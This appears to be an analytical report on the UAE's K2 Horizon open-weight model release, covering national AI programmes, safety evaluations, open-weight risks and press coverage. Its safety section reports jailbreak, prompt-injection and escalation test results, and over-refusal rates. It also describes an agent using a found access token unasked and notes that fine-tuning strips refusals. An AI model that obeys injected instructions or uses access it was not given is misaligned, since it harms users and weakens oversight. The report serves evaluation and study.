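Other governments have funded open models for different purposes. Switzerland's Apertus is the closest to K2 Horizon in openness. Its developers took unusual care to respect the rights of the people whose text they used. When a website asked AI developers not to use its content, the Apertus team also removed text collected before the request. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, offers the model to businesses that want to keep their data in Switzerland.

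Apertus is meant to be trustworthy public infrastructure, and its makers accepted weaker performance to use only data they could openly account for. IFM instead trained K2 Horizon on trillions of tokens from other companies' models. This probably made K2 Horizon better at agentic work, but a buyer who cares most about clean sources has good reason to prefer Apertus.

South Korea made its programme a contest between companies. In August 2025 the science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to spend about 530 billion won ($380 million). The ministry gave them access to chips and data and set a target of at least 95% of leading foreign models' performance. The teams were expected to release their models openly so that other Korean companies could build on them. SK Telecom's first entry had 519 billion parameters, more than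 K2 Horizon's flagship.

The ministry also required teams to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud for using part of an Alibaba model to process images. The first K2 Think, built entirely on Alibaba's weights, would have failed this test. K2 Horizon would probably pass because IFM trained all its weights itself, even though foreign models generated much of the training text.

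The public can judge the success of South Korea's approach more easily than that of the UAE's. The ministry announced a performance target and removed teams that fell short, whereas the UAE has published no target for IFM and doesn't make it compete with TII for funds. But the Korean programme requires much less disclosure, because Korean companies can build products with the weights alone.

Of K2 Horizon's foreign users, national projects like these may gain the most. A government that wants its own model cannot get far with another country's finished weights, but IFM's training code and trillions of tokens of synthetic text could save it a great deal of time. The licence allows this, and a project that used this material would give the UAE more influence than many downloads would. Switzerland might refuse the data because of its rules on sources, and countries with smaller budgets might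 not be able to afford the chips. The most likely users are therefore middle-sized countries that have computing power but no experienced team, though none is publicly known to have started from IFM's data.

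## Safety testing and the risks of a release that cannot be recalled

Anyone who builds on K2 Horizon takes on its safety weaknesses along with its abilities. IFM described those weaknesses in the last chapter of the November technical report, about ten weeks after it published the weights. MBZUAI's launch announcement contained no safety results, and the next day IFM's page for the compressed flagship listed only capability scores.

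IFM may have run some safety tests before the launch, but the first users had no published results. The K2 Team's citation for the documentation of the agent program used in the tests gives an access date of 21 September, so the team was probably still working on part of the evaluation after the launch.

### Harmful requests in conversation

The K2 Team put all six models through 88 sets of English test prompts, 16,458 prompts for each model. Some prompts ask directly for harmful content, some are jailbreaks, and some are harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. The team ran the same tests on Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and K2-V2, which skipped one set. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

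| Area | K2 Horizon flagship | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.800 | 0.637 |

The two models have the same average because K2 Horizon is easier to trick but more willing to help with harmless requests. The team warns against concluding from the averages that either model is safer.

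The flagship did best at refusing plainly harmful requests, where it scored 0.976, higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even the 0.9B model scored 0.873. But the flagship wrongly declined about half of the hardest harmless requests, and it scored only 0.760 on a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks. It was also fairly easily persuaded to ignore or reveal its developer's instructions. These problems were about as bad at every model size, so the team attributes them to how it trained the models.

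Four more tests concern the UAE. One uses adversarial requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, NGOs and critical infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of them, compared with 96% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team suggests that the foreign models missed some of the harm because they lacked regional context. Another explanation is that IFM defines harm more broadly than other developers do. The safety chapter gives no example prompts, so readers can't tell whether ordinary criticism of officials counts as harmful.

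The results of the second test are somewhat reassuring. It consists of leading questions about controversial subjects in the UAE, and the ideal answer is balanced. K2 Horizon declined 12% of these questions, compared with 29.5% for K2-V2, and answered 71% in a fully neutral way by IFM's standard. The last two tests measure knowledge, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored highest on both. On questions from a private database about the UAE's leadership, Kimi K3 scored 77.9% and K2 Horizon scored 66.5%.

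### Harmful tasks for agents

IFM built K2 Horizon mainly for agentic work, where a mistake can delete files or send private data to a stranger. The K2 Team gave the flagship 311 tasks on isolated computers, using a browser, files and a terminal. Of these, 57 were harmless. The other 254 introduced harm in one of three ways:

- In a direct request, the user openly asks for something malicious.
- In indirect prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless, but a web page or file that the agent reads contains hostile instructions.
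- In multi-round escalation, each step looks reasonable but the steps add up to harm.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, read the full record of each attempt in the first two groups and rated its severity from 0 to 3. People graded the escalation tasks. The table shows the percentage of malicious tasks in which the agent gave no usable help, defined as a severity below 2 or, for escalation tasks, a refusal of every harmful step.

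| Setting | Tasks | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 194 | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 40 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Multi-round escalation | 20 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| All malicious tasks | 254 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |

K2 Horizon gave usable help in about 106 of the 254 tasks and GLM-5.2 in about 72. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3's advantage of 18 tasks is less certain, because each model tried each task only once. The team says readers should not use the escalation results to rank the models.

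The flagship's safety depends heavily on how a request is worded. In tests of general malicious use, where the harm is explicit, it refused 84.3% of direct requests. It refused 30% of malicious tasks involving files, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2, and 23.1% of tasks that involved running malicious code, where the other models did about as badly. The team calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the vocabulary of an attack but often fails to check whether an action is authorised. The Terminal-Bench attempt in which the agent used an access token it had found fits this description, since nobody had asked it to do anything harmful.

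The prompt injection result is the most worrying for honest users. Hostile instructions in a page or file led K2 Horizon to do something harmful in 25 of 40 tasks. A company that asks for a routine summary of some documents could therefore lose data because of a sentence hidden in one of them.

GLM-5.2 was safer but completed fewer of the 57 harmless tasks, 77.2% compared with K2 Horizon's 86.0%. It refused only one of them, so excessive caution explains little of the difference.

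### What the K2 Team concluded

The K2 Team judged the flagship, the 32B and the 36B-A4B suitable for conversation, provided users test them for their own purpose and add external safeguards. It recommended narrower tasks for the 3.7B and 0.9B, which are weaker at recognising physical dangers and getting facts right. It did not include the 7B in either group.

The team was much more cautious about agents. It recommended that users have a person approve consequential actions, restrict access to files and code, and deal with prompt injection first. It wrote that "unattended or broad-authority agentic use is not supported by these results" for any of the six models.

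This conclusion is candid, but it came late. At the launch, IFM advertised K2 Horizon as "the first fully open model fleet for agents", a phrase that Cornelißen quoted, and MBZUAI called the flagship "enterprise-ready". Someone who set up an agent in September would not have had IFM's advice, based on its own tests, against leaving it unattended. The advice also matters for the UAE's plan to move half of its government's work to agentic AI. A ministry that used K2 Horizon would need staff to check the model's important actions, which would reduce the time saved.

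The results are probably optimistic too, because the team used fixed prompts, and a real attacker can try again after a refusal. The team did not test whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also did not test deception or persuasion.

### Why published weights are harder to make safe

A company that runs a closed model can undo a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-OSS-120B, because copies of the model's weights were already on other people's machines. Likewise, IFM can publish a safer version of K2 Horizon but can't make anyone install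 it.

Developers of closed models also have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a user's account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. People who run downloaded weights can leave out such filters, and the developer will not see how they use the model.

Users can also change the model itself. A small amount of further training can remove most of a model's refusals, and one skilled group can share the result with thousands of people who could not have done it themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even training on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. This matters for the 3.7B, which MBZUAI promotes as a "fine-tuning-friendly" size. A developer who adapts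 it for customer service should test its safety again afterwards.

Full openness adds a little to these risks because IFM has also published checkpoints from before post-training, which may have had less training to refuse requests. But removing refusals from the finished weights is already so easy that the extra checkpoints probably make little difference.

The K2 Team's refusal scores therefore describe the model that an honest user downloads, and show little about what a determined attacker could get from it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate this before a release by retraining the model for harmful purposes and measuring what it can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-OSS and found that the 120B model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling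 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The K2 Team reports no comparable test.

Because refusals are easy to remove from published weights, IFM's decision to give up some of K2-V2's jailbreak resistance for fewer needless refusals is more defensible than it would be for a closed model. Better resistance to jailbreaks does little against someone who can retrain the model, while needless refusals inconvenience every honest user. The decision most hurts companies that host K2 Horizon unmodified, because their customers can send jailbreaks but cannot retrain the model.

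### How much risk K2 Horizon adds

An open release is usually judged by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk it adds to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model adds little risk if criminals can already download a better one.

Open-weight models could help people carry out cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in this area at the time of its tests, four to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also thought it was probably the strongest when it came out in June. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is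 nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, shortly before K2 Horizon's launch.

K2 Horizon's flagship trailed even GLM-5.2 at command-line tasks and at modifying real software, so it is unlikely to be the best free tool for an attacker. This is an inference from general coding scores, as the K2 Team measured how often the flagship refuses to help with cyberattacks but not how much it could help when it doesn't refuse. There is even less evidence on biological weapons. The flagship's relative weakness in expert science is mildly reassuring, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of this risk.

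The smaller models might add more risk than the flagship. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-funded, expert attackers, because running and retraining them takes so much computing. That barrier doesn't apply to the 7B and 3.7B models, which are strong at software repair. Even so, anyone with one good graphics chip could instead use Alibaba's more capable Qwen3.8-27B.

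One objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Each developer slightly behind the leader can argue that its release changes nothing, but together these releases make capable models cheaper and easier to find.

The other objection is that marginal risk is a poor measure of the risk of accidents. If a hospital's K2 Horizon agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, the hospital can be harmed even though GLM-5.3 is also available. The hospital's risk depends on the model it chose, and in IFM's own tests GLM-5.2 would have been a safer choice.

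Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously than IFM released K2 Horizon. It first gave the model to selected security companies in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, recommend such staged releases for models with dangerous abilities. They recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier.

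By that standard, IFM could reasonably publish all of K2 Horizon's weights at once. Publishing them without any safety results is harder to defend, because the framework calls for basic safety practices and documentation even for the least risky models. The framework came out in November, too late for IFM to follow it, and Z.ai has an interest in rules that permit open releases. But testing a model before an irreversible release was not a new idea.

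### What safety researchers gain

Casper and colleagues argue that a science of open-model safety needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Their discussion of training data shows why. Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. If developers filter that knowledge out of the training text, further training can restore much less of it.

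The evidence for filtering is promising but mixed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Wallace and colleagues found that filtering had not worked for GPT-OSS. Casper and colleagues note that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much text they removed.

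Studies like O'Brien's trace an ability to its source by removing part of the training text, retraining the model and measuring the difference. With K2 Horizon, outsiders could try this on most of the data behind a modern model, though they would have to replace the rest. Retraining the 0.9B model would cost roughly $63,000 in computing at the illustrative price used earlier. A model that small might learn too little about dangerous subjects for the test to give a clear result, and retraining the larger ones would cost far more. The K2 Team's safety chapter does not mention filtering out dangerous material.

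The checkpoints could help explain shallow safety. Researchers could give the same malicious tasks to checkpoints from different stages of training to find out when the flagship learned to refuse harmful words, and whether its later training as an agent made it more willing to carry out harmful actions. The K2 Team found the same weakness at all six sizes, so lack of scale is an unlikely cause.

Researchers might identify which stage caused a problem but not which examples, because IFM withheld the finished data for the later stages. K2-V2 could be more useful for tracing the examples, since IFM released more of its later-stage data.

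### UAE rules and outside tests

Neither MBZUAI's announcement nor the K2 Team's safety chapter mentions a UAE law, an official approval or a voluntary commitment that governed the release. The state could have intervened through the university's trustees, but MBZUAI did not say at the launch whether they had reviewed the models' safety.

Two other Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and TII, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, as did Z.ai. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deployment, and to publish how they would manage those risks. MBZUAI was not among the original 16 signatories, and IFM did not yet exist. The commitments are voluntary and cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they might not have applied to K2 Horizon anyway.

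The K2 Team names no outside body that tested the models' safety, and nobody appears to have published an independent safety evaluation by early December. Outsiders don't need IFM's permission to run one, just as ETH Zurich's researchers didn't need it to examine K2 Think. Government testers have good reason to start with stronger models such as GLM-5.3, so the first independent evaluation of K2 Horizon may have to come from university researchers or a large customer that wants to check it before use.

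## How officials and the press presented the release

MBZUAI presented K2 Horizon as an achievement of the UAE, while Reuters and several foreign outlets presented it as a challenge to secretive AI companies. This section draws on MBZUAI's announcement and 14 press accounts of the launch, in English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese. The sample is small and five of the accounts come from UAE newspapers and news sites, so it can't show how the world's press treated the release.

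### The official message

MBZUAI addressed both an international and a domestic audience. Eric Xing said that such an important technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it", then credited the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". MBZUAI also wrote that the release cemented the country's leadership in advanced AI.

The university's headline called K2 Horizon "the world's largest fully open AI models in history", a claim about the models themselves. The text under the headline made the weaker claim that it was the largest fully open model release in AI history, which could refer to the whole package of models and data. Both claims depend on a narrow definition of full openness.

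The first K2 Think, built on Alibaba's weights, was less open than K2-65B, but MBZUAI described the K2 series as making steady progress toward transparency, from K2 through K2 Think and K2 Think V2 to K2 Horizon.

MBZUAI's January headline called K2 Think V2 the "UAE's fully sovereign" reasoning system, but its September announcement of K2 Horizon did not use the word "sovereign". MBZUAI gave no reason for the change. The news in January was that IFM had replaced a Chinese base model with its own, which was no longer new by September. Middle East AI News, a regional newsletter, named MBZUAI as its source but wrote that the release advanced the UAE's strategy of building "sovereign" AI systems. Whether that is true depends on what "sovereign" means. The newsletter disclosed that it had used AI to write and edit the article.

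### Ministers and the state news agency

There is no known statement about K2 Horizon by a minister, and no known report on it by the state news agency WAM. MBZUAI quoted only Xing and Hector Liu. None of the five UAE outlets credited WAM or quoted an official from outside the university. Either may still exist, but the state's leaders gave earlier K2 models more prominent support.

WAM covered K2-65B in May 2024, in *Mohamed bin Zayed University for Artificial Intelligence launches large language model 'K2-65B'*. K2 Think received much more attention in September 2025. The National (2025) reported that MBZUAI and G42 announced it on the late President Sheikh Khalifa's birth anniversary, and that President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed spoke about the country's progress in technology. Sheikh Tahnoon called the launch an important step for the UAE's position in AI and praised the partnership between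 MBZUAI and G42, according to *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), a page on the President's website.

K2 Think received more official attention than K2 Horizon, even though K2 Horizon is a much larger project and IFM trained its weights from scratch. One possible explanation is G42's role. Tahnoon chairs G42, which helped launch both versions of K2 Think, but MBZUAI did not name the company as a partner in K2 Horizon.

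The government also had other AI news to promote. In the middle of its K2 Horizon story, the Emirati site 24.ae linked to a report that, the day before, the Cabinet had approved an AI adviser for its meetings. Another link led to an offer from the government's AI office and Google to give university students in the UAE a free year of Google's AI subscription.

Officials' silence is weak evidence that the release lacked official support, since Abu Dhabi funds the university and Tahnoon appointed its trustees. But the claim of UAE leadership deserves less weight because it came from the institution that made the models, and no minister is known to have endorsed it.

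### Where the press got the story

Most of the 14 accounts drew on one of three sources. One was MBZUAI's announcement, which the Arabic coverage in the UAE relied on, as did The National and Middle East AI News. Al Bayan, 24.ae and Emarat Al Youm share whole sentences, including the one about the country's leadership, so they evidently worked from the same Arabic text.

IFM issued a second statement with a more scientific tone. *Abu Dhabi institute releases six fully open-source AI models* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, is the fullest account based on it. In the statement, Xing said, "This is open science, and we believe it's the best path forward for AI," and did not mention the UAE. tbreak quoted from the same remarks, and the Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA paraphrased them. The French technology site Goodtech used one of Xing's sentences as a headline without naming him.

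Xing told Reuters directly that he wanted to set a reference point for open releases and to influence regulators, aims he had not mentioned in either statement. *Abu Dhabi's IFM releases six fully open AI models*, on the regional site MEA Tech Watch, and *أبوظبي تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي مفتوحة المصدر بالكامل* (2026), on the Yemeni site Al Montasaf Net, both closely follow Reuters' account. The Al Montasaf Net article appeared within an hour of the Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

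The remaining two accounts started from other sources. In KIberblick, Cornelißen examined IFM's files, and 24/7 Wall St. wrote about a post by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### How the UAE's newspapers differed

The three Arabic outlets stated MBZUAI's biggest claim as fact. 24.ae went furthest. Its headline, *"K2 Horizon".. الإمارات تطلق أضخم حزمة نماذج AI مفتوحة بالكامل في العالم* (2026), credits the UAE rather than the university with launching the world's largest package of fully open models. A subheading drops "fully" and calls K2 Horizon the largest release of open AI models in history. That is wrong, because NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra alone has more parameters than all six K2 Horizon models together.

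Emarat Al Youm ran its story in the education section three days after the launch, under the headline *«جامعة محمد بن زايد» تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للعالم* (2026), or "Mohamed bin Zayed University launches six AI models for the world". The story ended with the sentence about UAE leadership. Neither Emarat Al Youm nor 24.ae quoted anyone. Al Bayan used a plain headline but printed Xing's statement in full, and was the only one of the five UAE outlets to include his remark about a country that decided to build AI.

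The two English-language newspapers in Abu Dhabi were more restrained. Aletihad mentioned neither the record nor the country's leadership. Combs, in The National, quoted the first two sentences of Xing's statement but left out the third, about the UAE. The National's headline called the models the "world's largest", while Combs wrote that the university described them as "one of the largest", a softer wording that is easier to defend but that MBZUAI did not use.

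The newspapers may have been writing for different readers. Arabic coverage in the UAE mainly reaches citizens and other Arab residents, who care about national leadership, while the English papers also write for foreign residents and investors. The difference could equally come from the papers' sources, since Aletihad used IFM's statement. Al Montasaf Net wrote in Arabic but took Reuters' approach, so language alone does not explain the difference.

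A column in Al Bayan a week after the launch suggests that K2 Horizon had not yet become the UAE's best-known model. The headline called AI the curriculum that the UAE exports, and the line above the text credited the country with developing an open-source model, K2 Think, and giving it to the world.

### Who checked the files

Nine of the accounts compare as follows, with foreign headlines translated or shortened:

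| Outlet | Headline claim | "Largest" in the text | People quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune (Reuters) | Abu Dhabi institute releases fully open-source models | No | Xing |
| The National (Combs) | World's largest "fully open" models | "One of the largest" | Xing, Liu |
| Aletihad | Six fully open-source models | No | Xing, Liu |
| Al Bayan | University launches K2 Horizon | Yes | Xing |
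| Emarat Al Youm | Six models for the world | Yes | Nobody |
| 24.ae | UAE launches largest fully open package | Yes | Nobody |
| SUN MEDIA | EleutherAI releases largest open-source fleet | Yes | Xing, Liu |
| Goodtech | "100% open source" fleet from Abu Dhabi | No | Xing, unnamed |
| KIberblick (Cornelißen) | Six models under Apache 2.0 | No | Nobody |

All nine described the models as fully open or close to it, but only Cornelißen reported checking this. Cornelißen found that the linked training data was unavailable, and looked up the context lengths in the configuration files because IFM's launch post did not mention them.

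On the same day, Goodtech reported that the weights and data sets could be downloaded freely (*K2 Horizon : la flotte d'IA 100 % open source venue d'Abou Dabi*, 2026). It did not describe trying the links, so it was probably repeating IFM's announcement. It did note that the post-training code was still to come, which is hard to reconcile with the "100% open source" in its title. Goodtech also wrote that the flagship could rival the largest proprietary models. MBZUAI had compared it only with leading open-weight models, though IFM called it "competitive with closed frontier models" on the flagship's page.

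Reuters had access to Xing, so it had less excuse than a small site for missing the problem. It reported that the release included intermediate checkpoints, although IFM's page for the flagship promised them for later. Al Bayan published its story one day after Cornelißen's article and Emarat Al Youm two days after, and both still said that every model came with its training data.

tbreak was more careful without checking the files. It attributed the list of materials to IFM, wrote "data-construction recipes or training data", and pointed out that rebuilding a large model takes substantial computing power. A reader of tbreak would have had a fairly accurate idea of what IFM was offering.

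24/7 Wall St. avoided the question by calling K2 Horizon only an open-weights model. Writing for investors, it argued that a 30-point improvement showed a laboratory outside the US closing the gap, and that free weights would put pressure on the prices of closed American models. But the improvement is relative to IFM's own earlier model, and the American models had improved as well, so it doesn't show that the gap was closing.

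### Errors in the coverage

SUN MEDIA made the most serious mistake by naming EleutherAI as the maker of K2 Horizon, in the headline and four more times in the text of *EleutherAI 發布業界最大開源 AI 模型艦隊 助推全球研發* (2026). EleutherAI is a separate non-profit research group known for its own open models. The article also calls Xing the founder of EleutherAI and Liu the director of its Silicon Valley laboratory, and says MBZUAI founded the group in May 2025.

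These details are correct for IFM, so a person or program seems to have replaced the institute's name throughout. SUN MEDIA said it had compiled the story from foreign reports. The release was meant to raise the UAE's standing, but a Taiwanese reader who saw only this article would have learned that a Gulf university was involved and credited the models to the wrong laboratory.

The UAE papers made smaller mistakes. Combs called IFM the "Institute of Foundational Models" and mixture-of-value attention "mixture of value architecture". Aletihad wrote that the models use this technique, but only the 36B-A4B does. MBZUAI invited that misunderstanding by listing the technique among the innovations of K2 Horizon as a whole.

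Cornelißen was the most careful, but the KIberblick article wrongly says that all the test scores came from IFM and that no independent measurements existed. Artificial Analysis had published its score for the flagship the previous day.

In its version of the Reuters story, The Express Tribune ran a picture supplied by MBZUAI with a caption saying that K2 Horizon "delivers top-tier performance in every size class". The whole caption is a sentence from MBZUAI's announcement, but the newspaper did not tell readers that the university was praising its own models.

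### The same day as GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, on the day K2 Horizon launched, but few journalists compared the two. None of the five UAE outlets mentioned Astra, and Reuters contrasted IFM with OpenAI only in general terms.

Cornelißen called K2 Horizon a more interesting model release than OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week and drew more attention. In Cornelißen's view, Astra showed what AI could now do, while K2 Horizon showed what an organisation could run for itself, which matters more to most teams when they plan a budget or decide who may process their data.

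Besides Astra, the release also had to compete for attention with headlines, which SUN MEDIA ran beside its story, that NVIDIA was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. People download K2 Horizon from Hugging Face, and for readers interested in open models, the purchase was probably bigger news than the release. NVIDIA, an American company that supplies IFM's chips, would then own the main channel through which IFM distributes its models, though the licence lets anyone host copies elsewhere.

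There is no sign that MBZUAI or OpenAI chose its date because of the other. The university's announcement mentions the summer's argument over open weights but not Astra. It is also unclear how much coverage K2 Horizon lost. The post by Artificial Analysis had 71 likes and eight reposts when 24/7 Wall St. reproduced it, but that may have been soon after it appeared.

### After the November report

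By 16 November, the date of the K2 Team's technical report, IFM had published most of the missing data, lowered the claimed speed-up from three times to 2.2 times and released its safety results. No press coverage of the report has been found, and the September articles by 24.ae and Aletihad still contain the threefold figure.

The K2 Team's abstract differs from the university's announcement. It claims only that the models match or beat "strong open models of their size" on agentic and coding tests. It mentions neither the UAE nor a record, which is normal for a scientific paper.

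The Emirati press had meanwhile moved on to IFM's next product. On 11 November the Arabic edition of Aletihad covered PAN 2, a model that takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what might happen next (*جامعة محمد بن زايد للذكاء الاصطناعي تطلق "بان 2".. نموذج مفتوح المصدر لمحاكاة الواقع*, 2026). The newspaper called it open source and suggested uses in robotics and education. Launches are easier to report on than long technical reports, which take time and expertise to read, and this benefits any laboratory whose first claims are stronger than its later ones.

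### A national achievement from a global laboratory

IFM has offices in three countries, which complicates the claim that the UAE built the model. The institute describes itself in *About the Institute of Foundation Models* as "a global center of excellence" headquartered in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI held its launch event at the Computer History Museum in California, and one of the two people MBZUAI quoted about K2 Horizon runs the Silicon Valley laboratory.

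Press reports differed in whether they mentioned IFM's foreign offices. 24.ae made the UAE the subject of its headline and did not mention them. Reuters also left them out, calling IFM an Abu Dhabi-based institute. Aletihad called IFM a global institute and listed all three sites, and Goodtech told its French readers that teams in the UAE, Silicon Valley and Paris had developed the models.

MBZUAI tried to reconcile the two descriptions by writing that the three offices place "frontier model development in the UAE" while attracting talent from leading AI centres elsewhere. But it did not say how many people work at each office or which of them trained the models.

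The phrase "developed by national institutions" accurately describes who owns and directs the project. Many countries run research programmes with foreign staff and sites, and a small country could hardly build a large model quickly without them. The phrase misleads only readers who take it to mean that people in the UAE did most of the work, but a reader of 24.ae would have had little reason to think otherwise.
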